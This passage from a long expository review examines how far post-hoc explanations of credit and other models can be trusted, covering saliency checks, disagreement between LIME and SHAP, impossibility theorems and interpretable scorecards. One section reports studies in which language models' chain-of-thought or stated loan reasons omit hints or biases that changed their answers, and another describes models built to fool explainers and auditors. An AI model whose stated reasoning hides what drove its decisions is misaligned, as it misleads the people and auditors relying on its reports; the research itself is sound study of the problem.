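The linear explanation has perfect fidelity, yet it adds 3 points for belonging to group X, which the real score never uses. A straight line cannot follow the score's sharp drop between ages 20 and 30, so the group term makes up the difference. Anyone able to run the real score could expose the error by changing a person's group but not their age. Outsiders could not do this with COMPAS because its owner keeps it secret.

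Rudin's objection applies to only part of ProPublica's case. The article said that race was not one of the questions used to calculate the score. Its best-known finding comes from comparing scores with outcomes, so it needs no surrogate model and holds however COMPAS calculates its scores. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. People disagree about whether such a gap is unfair, but that dispute is separate from Rudin's objection.

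Rudin proposes calling surrogates and similar methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they show how predictions relate to features and may not describe how the model calculates them. She would rather replace COMPAS with a readable model, such as a short rule list that is about as accurate.

### Do saliency maps depend on what the network learned?

Saliency maps may not show why an image classifier chose a label, even though they are computed from the classifier's own gradients rather than from a surrogate model. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the map explaining "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map explaining "transverse flute". Researchers usually display only the map for the correct label, which readers would probably find convincing on its own.

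Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could memorise the training images but not learn what any object looks like. If a map hardly changes in either test, it cannot explain what the original network learned.

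Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp pictures, failed because its maps barely changed when the upper layers were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning. Integrated gradients had a milder problem. It multiplies the gradients by the image's pixel values, so the outline of the object could remain visible after randomisation.

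In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed the failure and found a mathematical reason for it. In guided backpropagation and several related methods, the signal passed back through the network converges to the same pattern whatever the later layers contain.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) questioned whether passing these tests is good evidence that a map is faithful. A map of pure noise scores very well because it changes completely every time. They also showed that randomising a network from the output backwards preserves some properties of its internal signals, so a faithful map might rightly keep some of its structure. In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) proposed fixes, including averaging out noise before the comparison.

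The tests are therefore better for rejecting a method than for approving one. A lender could use the second test on loan data by shuffling the record of who defaulted, retraining the model and recomputing the explanations. If the same features ranked highest with the same values, the explanations would reflect the borrowers' data rather than what the model had learned about default.

### When methods disagree

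Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data that included German loans and COMPAS records. One of their measures was

feature agreement = features that both methods rank in their top k ÷ k

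If LIME's top three features are income, debt and age, and SHAP's are income, debt and loan size, the agreement is 2/3. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same order or the same sign. The methods often disagreed, and they disagreed more on the stricter measures.

The researchers also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. Most had no principled way to decide. Some chose a method they knew or preferred SHAP for its theoretical basis, and others chose the explanation that matched their expectations. Choosing by expectation is risky when the purpose is to find faults, because users will tend to reject an explanation that shows the model has learned something strange.

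Ornatowski's (2023) master's thesis, *Explainable Machine Learning for Credit Risk Assessment*, used 2018 data on about 450,000 German companies to predict which would become insolvent in 2019. A neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted best, but post-hoc methods did not show conclusively which variables were mainly responsible for their predictions. Ornatowski suggested that a slightly less accurate decision tree might be worth having.

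Later researchers tried to find out which method is right using artificial data with known answers. Ayad and colleagues generated 24 data sets with two features. In half of them the outcome depended equally on both features, so each should have received 0.5, but most methods favoured one. In the rest the outcome depended on only one feature, but the researchers set the correct importance of the unused feature equal to its correlation with the used one. With a correlation of 0.9, a method that gives the unused feature zero, as interventional SHAP is designed to do, counts as wrong, so part of the measured error comes from a disagreement about what importance means.

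Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, found the same difficulty in the measures of faithfulness themselves. Two common ones are

comprehensiveness = prediction − prediction with the named features removed

sufficiency = prediction − prediction with only the named features kept

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the named features, and low sufficiency, because they nearly reproduce the prediction on their own. Suppose a model starts from a risk of 0.10 and adds 0.15 for a high loan-to-value ratio. It also adds 0.25 if the file shows a missed payment, a debt sent to collectors, or both. The model gives an applicant with all three problems a risk of 0.50, and the bank wants to name one reason.

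| Reason named | Risk without it | Risk with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| High loan-to-value | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Removing loan-to-value lowers the risk by 0.15, so it scores higher on comprehensiveness than the missed payment. Removing the missed payment changes nothing because the debt sent to collectors has the same effect. But the missed payment scores higher on sufficiency, because it keeps the risk at 0.35 on its own. Shanklin and colleagues proved that these two measures, and a third that checks whether attributions predict changes in the output, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others.

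They conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. The explanation "missed payment" could mean that the model would have predicted a lower risk without the missed payment, which is false here, or that the missed payment was enough to raise the predicted risk substantially, which is true.

In the US, Regulation B gives lenders a choice of methods for selecting reasons, but under its official interpretation the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo, which combines related features into factors and uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile among those factors. With a reference profile that has none of the three problems, if the bank kept the features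 separate, loan-to-value would get 0.15 and the missed payment and the debt sent to collectors would get 0.125 each, so the bank would name loan-to-value as the main reason. If the bank first combined the missed payment and the debt into "credit history", that factor would get 0.25 and become the main reason, even though the model and the applicant had not changed.

### Models built to mislead

The errors so far are accidental, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can also hide a model's bias on purpose. They built models that used only a protected characteristic to make decisions about real records, such as race, or gender for German loans. LIME and SHAP often identified a harmless feature as the most important one instead. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

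In *Preventing deception with explanation methods using focused sampling*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2022) responded with better sampling that made both methods harder to deceive. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed ways to detect such models and recover a more faithful explanation. However, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) found in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* that a company can also mislead an auditor who relies on comparison data the company supplies.

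None of this shows that lenders do such things, but it means that an explanation that shows no discrimination is weak evidence when the company under audit controls the model and the data. An auditor with direct access could compare decisions on realistic pairs of applications that differ only in the protected characteristic.

### The defence from reliability

Some philosophers think critics of post-hoc explanation ask for too much. People often accept the results of a process because it has a good record, even if nobody can follow every step. The philosopher Juan Durán argues that a belief based on a computer's output can likewise be justified if the method is technically robust, fits expert scientific practice and has earned acceptance among scientists. In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) uses Durán's account to defend explanations of opaque scientific models. Scientists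 learn from simplified models that they know are partly false, and Oh argues that they can also learn from approximate explanations if they know where these are inaccurate and test what follows from them.

Oh's main case is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained a model to recognise the disease from images of pancreas tissue. Explanation methods highlighted features that the standard account of the disease does not emphasise, including the position of fat cells. This led the researchers to measure the distance from fat cells to the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The evidence for a link with diabetes came from these measurements rather than from the explanation. After controlling for age, sex and body mass, the researchers found that the distance was shorter in patients with diabetes.

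In reply to Rudin, Oh points out that an interpretable model is also a simplification, because it only approximates the world, just as a post-hoc explanation approximates a model. This reply is fair if the aim is to learn about a disease, but less convincing for a loan refusal. A readable scorecard may simplify the borrower's finances, but if the lender used it to refuse the loan, the reasons it shows are the true reasons for the decision, while those drawn from a surrogate might not be. Oh defends post-hoc explanations only for scientific uses of models that researchers can access, and sets aside ethical obligations.

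Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, narrow Oh's claim further. They argue that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation is not enough to show how the world works. Reliability measures how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

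For example, suppose that job loss causes default, and everyone who loses a job also stops paying the phone bill. One model uses job loss and another uses unpaid phone bills. Both predict perfectly, and a faithful explanation of each names the feature it uses. Only one feature causes default, but the lender can't tell which from the predictions or the explanations. It would need outside evidence, such as whether people still default when a charity pays their phone bills.

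Oh and Jin still allow explanations to suggest hypotheses, but say that even this takes some outside knowledge to separate promising features from accidents of the data. The 2024 defence already called for testing such hypotheses, and the reply makes clear that only this testing can justify a claim about causes. The refused borrower's question is unaffected, since she wants to know what the model did, and she can learn that from a faithful explanation.

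### The reasons language models give

Rudin's advice assumes that an organisation could use a readable model instead of a black box. Leonelli argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) that this is no longer an option in many domains that now use large language models, because a decision tree cannot do the same work. That seems right for work with long documents, though not for assessing a loan application with a dozen fields.

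Language models can also generate explanations for their answers in plain English. Many produce a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem before the answer. These explanations are also model outputs, and they may omit what determined the answer. Researchers test this by changing one thing in the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as a match between whether the change altered the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. An explanation is therefore unfaithful if it omits a factor that altered the decision or cites one that did not.

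The best-known tests check whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models exam questions with a hint about the answer. When they used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in their reasoning 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer in the hint. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The reasoning acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a leaked answer key, but only 35.5% of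 the time when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer.

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result, and Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. On the same answers, a second grading system that began with a keyword search gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For hints that cited a Stanford professor's opinion, the first system gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas the first system more strictly checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

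A customer might see only the final answer, and most final answers left out the hints. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and zero. Young suspects that models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning.

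In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found similar omissions in loan decisions, a less artificial setting than exam hints. They asked seven language models to approve or reject up to 2,500 synthetic applications, each in two versions that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or religion. They reported an attribute if it shifted the approval rate significantly and the models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

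The shifts ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured women, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than those from the majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair with identical finances, it rejected the first version, citing too high a debt-to-income ratio, and approved the second, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio. Each reason sounds sensible on its own, so a loan officer who saw only one file would have no reason to doubt it.

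The overall shift is stronger evidence than any single flip. A small change of wording can flip a borderline decision even when religion has no influence on it, and the model's reasoning then leaves nothing out by not mentioning religion. The 12.4% may therefore make the reasoning look somewhat less faithful than it was. The program that rewrote the applications could also have changed more than the intended attribute, although Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out 42% of the candidate attributes for this reason. When they tested their method on models they had deliberately biased, it found 85% of the hidden biases and never classified an openly stated bias as hidden.

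Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the other kind of failure, a stated reason that played no part in the decision. Rastogi had models pick the right answer from several short profiles and identify what a rejected profile lacked, then added that fact to the profile and asked again. The lending equivalent is a model that rejects an applicant for lack of proof of income and is then given the same file with the proof attached.

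In a preliminary round, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing. The main experiment used six small open models in three designs. In one design, when only one of two added sentences changed the model's choice, it was the missing fact 3.57 times as often as an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The other two designs showed no significant difference for the rejected profile. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned.

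## What can be proved about the limits of explanations

Better software might fix some of the failures described so far, but others occur because a short explanation can contain so little information. Models B and C illustrate this. They use the same two features as Model A, a high loan-to-value ratio and a past delinquency. As before, each combination of these features covers a quarter of borrowers, and the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.22.

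| Model | Risk with neither factor | Risk with either one | Risk with both | SHAP value of each factor, for a borrower with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

All three models have an average prediction of 0.25 and treat the two factors alike, so SHAP divides the remaining 0.25 of the borrower's predicted risk equally between them. A refused borrower with both factors therefore gets the same prediction and the same explanation whichever model the bank uses. If the delinquency later drops off her credit record, her predicted risk falls to 0.20 under Model A and 0.05 under Model C, and the bank approves her. Under Model B it falls only to 0.25, and the bank refuses her again. Under Model C, lowering her loan-to-value ratio as well would raise her predicted risk to 0.40.

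Infinitely many models share this explanation. SHAP values of 0.125 each mean that the average prediction is 0.25 and that the risk is the same with either factor alone. If that risk is r, the risk with neither factor must be 0.50 − 2r, and r can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The threshold of 0.22 is inside this range, so the borrower cannot tell from the SHAP values whether removing the delinquency would be enough. The bank can find out for her by running its model once on her record without the delinquency.

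### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a similar ambiguity affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on some comparison data. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's number depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as strengths.

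Suppose somebody wants to know whether a slightly higher value of one feature would raise or lower the predicted risk, and answers from the attributions alone, by any rule they like. Let p be the rule's lowest chance of being right among models in which the risk rises, and q its lowest chance among models in which the risk falls. The theorem is that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves this, with p and q both 0.5. So does a person who always answers "rises", with p = 1 and q = 0. The theorem has two conditions:

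- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the borrower's own, and some of the comparison data fall outside the small range in question.
- The model could be any member of a rich set. The set must allow the behaviours in question near the borrower, combined with functions made of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size qualify, but linear models do not.

Models A, B and C illustrate the theorem without meeting its conditions, since a yes/no feature has no range of nearby values.

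The proof works because the comparison data can be far from the borrower. For example, suppose a model uses only the loan-to-value ratio and predicts a risk of 0.30 for a borrower at 90%. If its average prediction is 0.20, a complete method has to give the ratio 0.10. Around 90%, the predicted risk might rise or fall by 0.01 for each percentage point. The attribution can be 0.10 in both cases, because different predictions for loans far from 90% can keep the average at 0.20. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can combine any behaviour near the borrower with any attribution.

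A positive attribution for the loan-to-value ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that a smaller loan would help the applicant, and an auditor can't conclude from an attribution of zero that the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues describe researchers who made this inference when studying which patients a clinical trial should admit. The researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

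Since p and q are worst cases, a rule could fail this test and still be right about most models that people train. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a very simple family of one-feature models and proved that, on average over the family, the attribution had the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. The experiments did not include combinations of decision trees, which are more common in credit than neural networks, so they don't show how often SHAP misleads on a typical credit model.

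Gradients can do better here because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the borrower. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. In the smooth versions of Models A, B and C, the slopes for a borrower with both factors are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45, which equal the reductions in risk from removing one factor. They match because these models are so simple, and in general a slope may give no information about the effect of a change as large as paying off half a loan.

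### Which explanations narrow down the model

Günther and colleagues asked more generally whether an explanation reveals anything about a model beyond the prediction itself. Their answer depends on what the recipient already knows. She might know only that the bank uses some decision tree, or also that the tree uses at most three questions. The models that fit this knowledge form a set F. The prediction reduces F to the models that would give her that prediction, and the explanation reduces it further to those that would also give her that explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if this last set is less complex than the set left by the prediction alone.

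The measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit pure noise. Take n random borrowers and toss a coin for each, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the function in the set whose outputs match the coins best, and average the result over many repetitions:

R(F) = average of [ best over f in F of (1/n) × Σ coinᵢ × f(borrowerᵢ) ]

Suppose outputs lie between −1 and +1 and there are two borrowers. If F contains every possible function, some function matches both coins however they land, so the complexity is 1. If F contains only constant functions, which give everybody the same output, the best one matches both coins when they agree and scores zero when they differ, so the complexity is 0.5. If F contains a single function, we can't choose a function to fit the coins, so the complexity is 0.

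This definition disqualifies some explanations that pass other tests. If the bank says "we refused you because your predicted risk was 0.50", the statement is perfectly faithful to the model, but it rules out no models beyond those the prediction already ruled out. A plausible story that the bank made up without looking at the model also rules out no further models.

Günther and colleagues proved the following results, which assume that the bank computes each explanation perfectly:

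| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | (no such result) | a decision tree, even of any depth |
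| Weak counterfactual (a nearby record with a different decision) | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Strong counterfactual (the nearest such record) | (no such result) | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The gradient result holds because a function that can bend arbitrarily sharply can have any slope at the borrower's exact position and behave in an unrelated way very close by. Limiting the steepness is not enough, because the slope could still change abruptly. The method can fail even on a nearly linear model if the model has tiny ripples, since the gradient then measures the ripple at the borrower's position.

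SHAP is less safe than its averaging over the whole population suggests. The SHAP values for one borrower depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for records that share at least one exact value with hers. If the features are continuous, hardly anybody else has exactly her income or balance. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate those records in very thin slices, give them outputs that produce the required SHAP values, and predict anything for everyone else.

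The same argument applies to additive models built from such trees, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution for this borrower exactly. If income's contribution can jump up and down without limit, knowing its value at an income of £31,250 does not help predict its value at £31,300.

These arguments do not apply to perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals, because each describes a whole region. A perfect anchor covers practically every borrower who meets its conditions, and a strong counterfactual covers every record closer to the borrower's own than the counterfactual record is. Programs used in practice seldom guarantee either kind of explanation.

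The result on imperfect anchors also shows how strict the definition of "informative" is. Suppose 95% of borrowers with a credit score of 649 or less get the same decision. That is useful to know, but it counts as uninformative because a sufficiently deep tree can place the 5% of exceptions wherever they are needed to fit any finite sample of borrowers. "Not informative" therefore means that the explanation doesn't restrict what the model could do in the worst case, though a person who expects ordinary applicants can still learn from it.

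Models A, B and C show the opposite problem, in which an explanation counts as informative but doesn't answer the question. A borrower who knows only that a model has two yes/no features and gives her a risk of 0.50 doesn't know its outputs for the other three combinations of features, each of which is between 0 and 1. The SHAP values reduce these three unknowns to one, r, between 0 and 0.25. Günther and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for models that are constant within the cells of a known grid. They describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, and here the borrower has learned a good deal about the model but still doesn't know whether the bank would approve her.

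SHAP can become uninformative even on a grid if some combinations of features never occur. For example, when two features always have the same value in real files, interventional SHAP still runs the model on files where they differ. A developer could change the model's outputs for those impossible files, and so change the SHAP values, without altering the decision on any real borrower. Researchers have used this weakness to hide biased models from SHAP. SHAP values can also be distorted by accident, because a model's outputs for impossible files may be arbitrary when no training data constrained them.

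Günther and colleagues propose that developers either disclose limits on the model or add more information to the explanation. For a gradient, the developer could add a radius within which the gradient is guaranteed to change only gradually. They prove that this makes gradients informative for any differentiable function of limited steepness. Without such additions, they find it hard to imagine current local explanations being appropriate for auditing or for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act.

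That conclusion is reasonable for an auditor, who wants to know how the model treats many people, but it is too strong for an applicant. If a bank tells her that it would approve her with another £20,000 of deposit, she learns something true and useful about her own case, even if it is only a weak counterfactual and reveals nothing about other borrowers. Günther and colleagues reply to this objection that nobody can judge a method formally while treating each explanation in isolation. That is a good reason to study methods as they do, but it doesn't make the bank's answer less useful to the applicant.

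How much the positive results help depends on how tight the limits are. A typical credit model adds up hundreds of small trees. Combining 500 trees of depth 6 into a single tree could require a depth of up to 3,000, so the limit is very loose. The theorems show only that the complexity falls, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring by how much to future work. People often set their own limit by assuming that the model is simple. This worked for the applicants who figured out JPMorgan's 5/24 rule because the rule really was simple.

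### Correlated features and retrained models

A bank replaces its model from time to time, and two versions with the same accuracy may give different reasons. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful**: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
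- **Stable**: the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete**: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to Bilodeau and colleagues' use of the word.)

For the proof, suppose a bank trains two models on the same data with different random seeds. Income has a larger attribution than the debt-to-income ratio in the first model and a smaller one in the second.

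1. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Say it is income.
2. A stable ranking must then put income first for the second model too.
3. A faithful ranking must put the debt ratio first for the second model, which contradicts step 2.

If the ranking puts the debt ratio first instead, the same contradiction arises with the first model.

Correlation between features makes such pairs of models common within the Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict about equally well, though the steps above don't depend on it. In gradient boosting, for example, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree splits on income, it captures much of the information that income shares with the debt ratio, so later trees gain less by splitting on the debt ratio. With another random seed, the first tree may split on the debt ratio instead, reversing the order.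 When two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each ranks first in half of the models.

The theorem is narrower than its name implies. "Stable" here means that one fixed ranking must hold for every model, so any real difference between two models makes a stable ranking impossible. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a single deployed model always gives a reproducible ranking. If an applicant asks why this model refused her, the theorem doesn't rule out a faithful answer. It becomes a problem when the bank retrains the model, or when someone treats one model's ranking as a finding about what drives default in general.

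Caraker and colleagues measured how often rankings change by training 20 XGBoost models, each with a different seed, on each of 77 public datasets. They examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and called a pair unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. At least one pair was unstable in 52 datasets (68%). The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

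A dataset counts as unstable if it has at least one unstable pair, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs, so the figure for large datasets is high partly because they have more pairs. Caraker and colleagues describe 68% as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But chance can also make a mostly stable pair look unstable. A pair whose order reverses in only 5% of all possible models has about an 8% chance of reversing in three or more out of 20. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but not that 68% of published rankings are unreliable.

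The ranking of two features is unstable only if they are correlated with each other and about equally important. In a credit simulation where income and the debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99, their order flipped in 8% of cases, well below the theoretical worst case of 50%. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in 32,581 real loans labelled as LendingClub data. A borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to predictions, so changing the seed did not reverse their order.

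Where those conditions hold, the main reason an applicant receives for a refusal could depend on which model the lender uses. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 models and compared the main reasons for refusal across them. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason under a different model. The most common change was between salary and bonus. If a lender reported all five types as "income", the reason would no longer change from one type to another, but it could still change between income and another feature.

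Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, studied the same problem with more models on a single dataset of 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan. They trained 100 XGBoost models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were almost equally good. The chance that a model gave a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter ranged from 77.4% to 78.1%. For each model, Lin and Wang added up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over all accounts and ranked the features by the totals. Some features kept a consistent rank across the models and others did not, and this consistency was related to the feature's importance.

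Caraker and colleagues used 10,000 accounts from the same dataset, and their results suggest that some of the inconsistency comes from the six monthly bills recorded for each customer. Bills for neighbouring months carry nearly the same information, so a bank can learn little from whether the fifth month's bill ranks above the sixth's. The two studies agree that nearly identical accuracy doesn't guarantee identical explanations, and that a validator should check stability feature by feature. Both measure global importance, but Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations for individual applicants are at least as unstable on average, if the variation between models is roughly independent of the variation between borrowers.

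The same instability affects audits for discrimination. Suppose postcode, which may stand in for race, is correlated with income and about equally important. An auditor who flags postcode only if it ranks above income would reach opposite conclusions about two versions of the model. Caraker and colleagues liken such an audit to a coin flip. But two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same settings would still agree.

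### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method trains several models with different seeds, averages each feature's SHAP importance across them, and reports a tie where the averages are too close to separate. The bank still uses its existing model for decisions.

The number of models needed depends on how far apart the features are. Let Δ be the true difference between two features' average importance, and σ the amount by which that difference typically varies from one model to another. Averaging over M models reduces the variation to σ/√M. To keep the chance of a reversed order at or below 5%, the bank needs

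M ≥ 2.71 × σ² ÷ Δ²

Eleven models are enough if the difference is half the variation, but the bank needs about 120 if it is 0.15 of the variation. When two features are exactly equal, adding more models cannot separate them, and a tie is the correct answer.

On a small German credit dataset, the applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone swapped ranks in 40% of comparisons between single models. Averaging over 25 models eliminated these swaps. On the Taiwanese data, averaging over 25 models reduced the average swap rate for correlated pairs to 4%, but one pair of monthly bills still swapped ranks 16% of the time.

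Averaging explanations across models has a serious drawback for a refused applicant, because the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the model that refused her. Suppose the deployed model uses income and ignores the debt ratio, while half of the other models do the reverse. The average would show that both matter, and the bank would give her the debt ratio as a reason even though it played no part in the decision. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaged explanations for refusal notices and call them compliant, but that is doubtful, because the official interpretation of Regulation B requires reasons that describe the factors actually scored. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend showing its own SHAP values next to the average, with a warning about instability.

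The bank can avoid the conflict by averaging the models' predictions as well as their explanations. If it trains 25 models and decides using their mean prediction, the mean of their SHAP values for an applicant is exactly the SHAP explanation of that decision, because Shapley values add up across models. The explanation is then both more stable and faithful to the system in use. The drawback is that the black box now contains 25 models instead of one.

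### Questions that explanations can still answer

Bilodeau and colleagues and Günther and colleagues obtained their negative results by assuming that the recipient knows very little about the model. Learning one more fact about it can change the outcome. If the bank tells the refused borrower that its model is additive, so that each factor adds a fixed amount whatever the other one is, only Model B fits her SHAP values. She can then work out that each factor adds 0.25 and that losing the delinquency would leave her at 0.25, still above the threshold. If the bank instead tells her only that an extra risk factor never lowers the predicted risk, she can rule out Model C but can't tell whether the model is A or B. Either statement helps only if it is true, so somebody has to check it, and that is far easier if the bank built the restriction into the model than if it only observed the pattern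 afterwards.

Another option is to ask a narrower question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model as many times as the task requires. It takes one run to answer "Would you approve me without the delinquency?" and many, though still a manageable number, to answer "Does the model ever use the missed-phone-bill flag?" For the second question, an auditor could draw 3,000 random files, switch the flag in each and compare the outputs. If none changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the flag affects fewer than one in 1,000 files of that kind. Questions about many features at once are harder to answer because the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of features. In one example with ten features, they calculate that detecting a small effect with 90% reliability would take about 20,000 runs.

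Attributions can help an auditor decide which features to test first. If SHAP gives the phone-bill flag a surprisingly large attribution, the auditor can start with that flag. If the attribution is misleading, the auditor wastes some computing time but doesn't draw a false conclusion from it. But the auditor should not skip a feature just because its attribution is zero, since the model can still depend heavily on it.

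## Whether interpretable models can replace black boxes

A bank that makes its decisions with an interpretable model needs no separate explanation for a refusal, because the calculation contains the reasons. The usual objection is that a model simple enough to read will predict less accurately. Whether it does depends on the data and the kind of model, since interpretable models range from a sum that fits on an index card to lookup tables with thousands of numbers.

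### Points scorecards

A scorecard can convert its total into a risk instead of a yes or no. Rudin gives a five-line scorecard that estimates the chance that police will rearrest a released prisoner within three years. For example, people get a point for being 18 to 24 at release and another for having at least two prior arrests, and they lose a point for being 40 or older.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
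|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The risks in the table follow a simple formula:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − score))

Each extra point on the scorecard multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A parole officer can add up the points by hand and see what the scorecard leaves out.

An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose these lines and points from data. It searches for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

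average prediction error + λ × number of lines

The error measure penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to make the scorecard one line shorter. The search is hard because the points must be whole numbers. A designer could instead fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights, but Rudin says this tends to produce inaccurate scorecards.

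### Altman's Z-score

Bankruptcy prediction has had a readable model since 1968, when the finance professor Edward Altman published *Financial Ratios, Discriminant Analysis and the Prediction of Corporate Bankruptcy*. Altman compared 33 manufacturers that had gone bankrupt with 33 that had not, and looked for the weighted sum of financial ratios that best separated the two groups. The resulting formula uses five ratios, and the table shows it applied to an invented firm with total assets of £100 million.

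| Ratio | Firm's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working capital (current assets minus short-term debts) ÷ total assets | 10 ÷ 100 = 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.120 |
| Retained earnings (past profits kept in the firm) ÷ total assets | 15 ÷ 100 = 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.210 |
| Earnings before interest and tax ÷ total assets | 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 | 3.3 | 0.165 |
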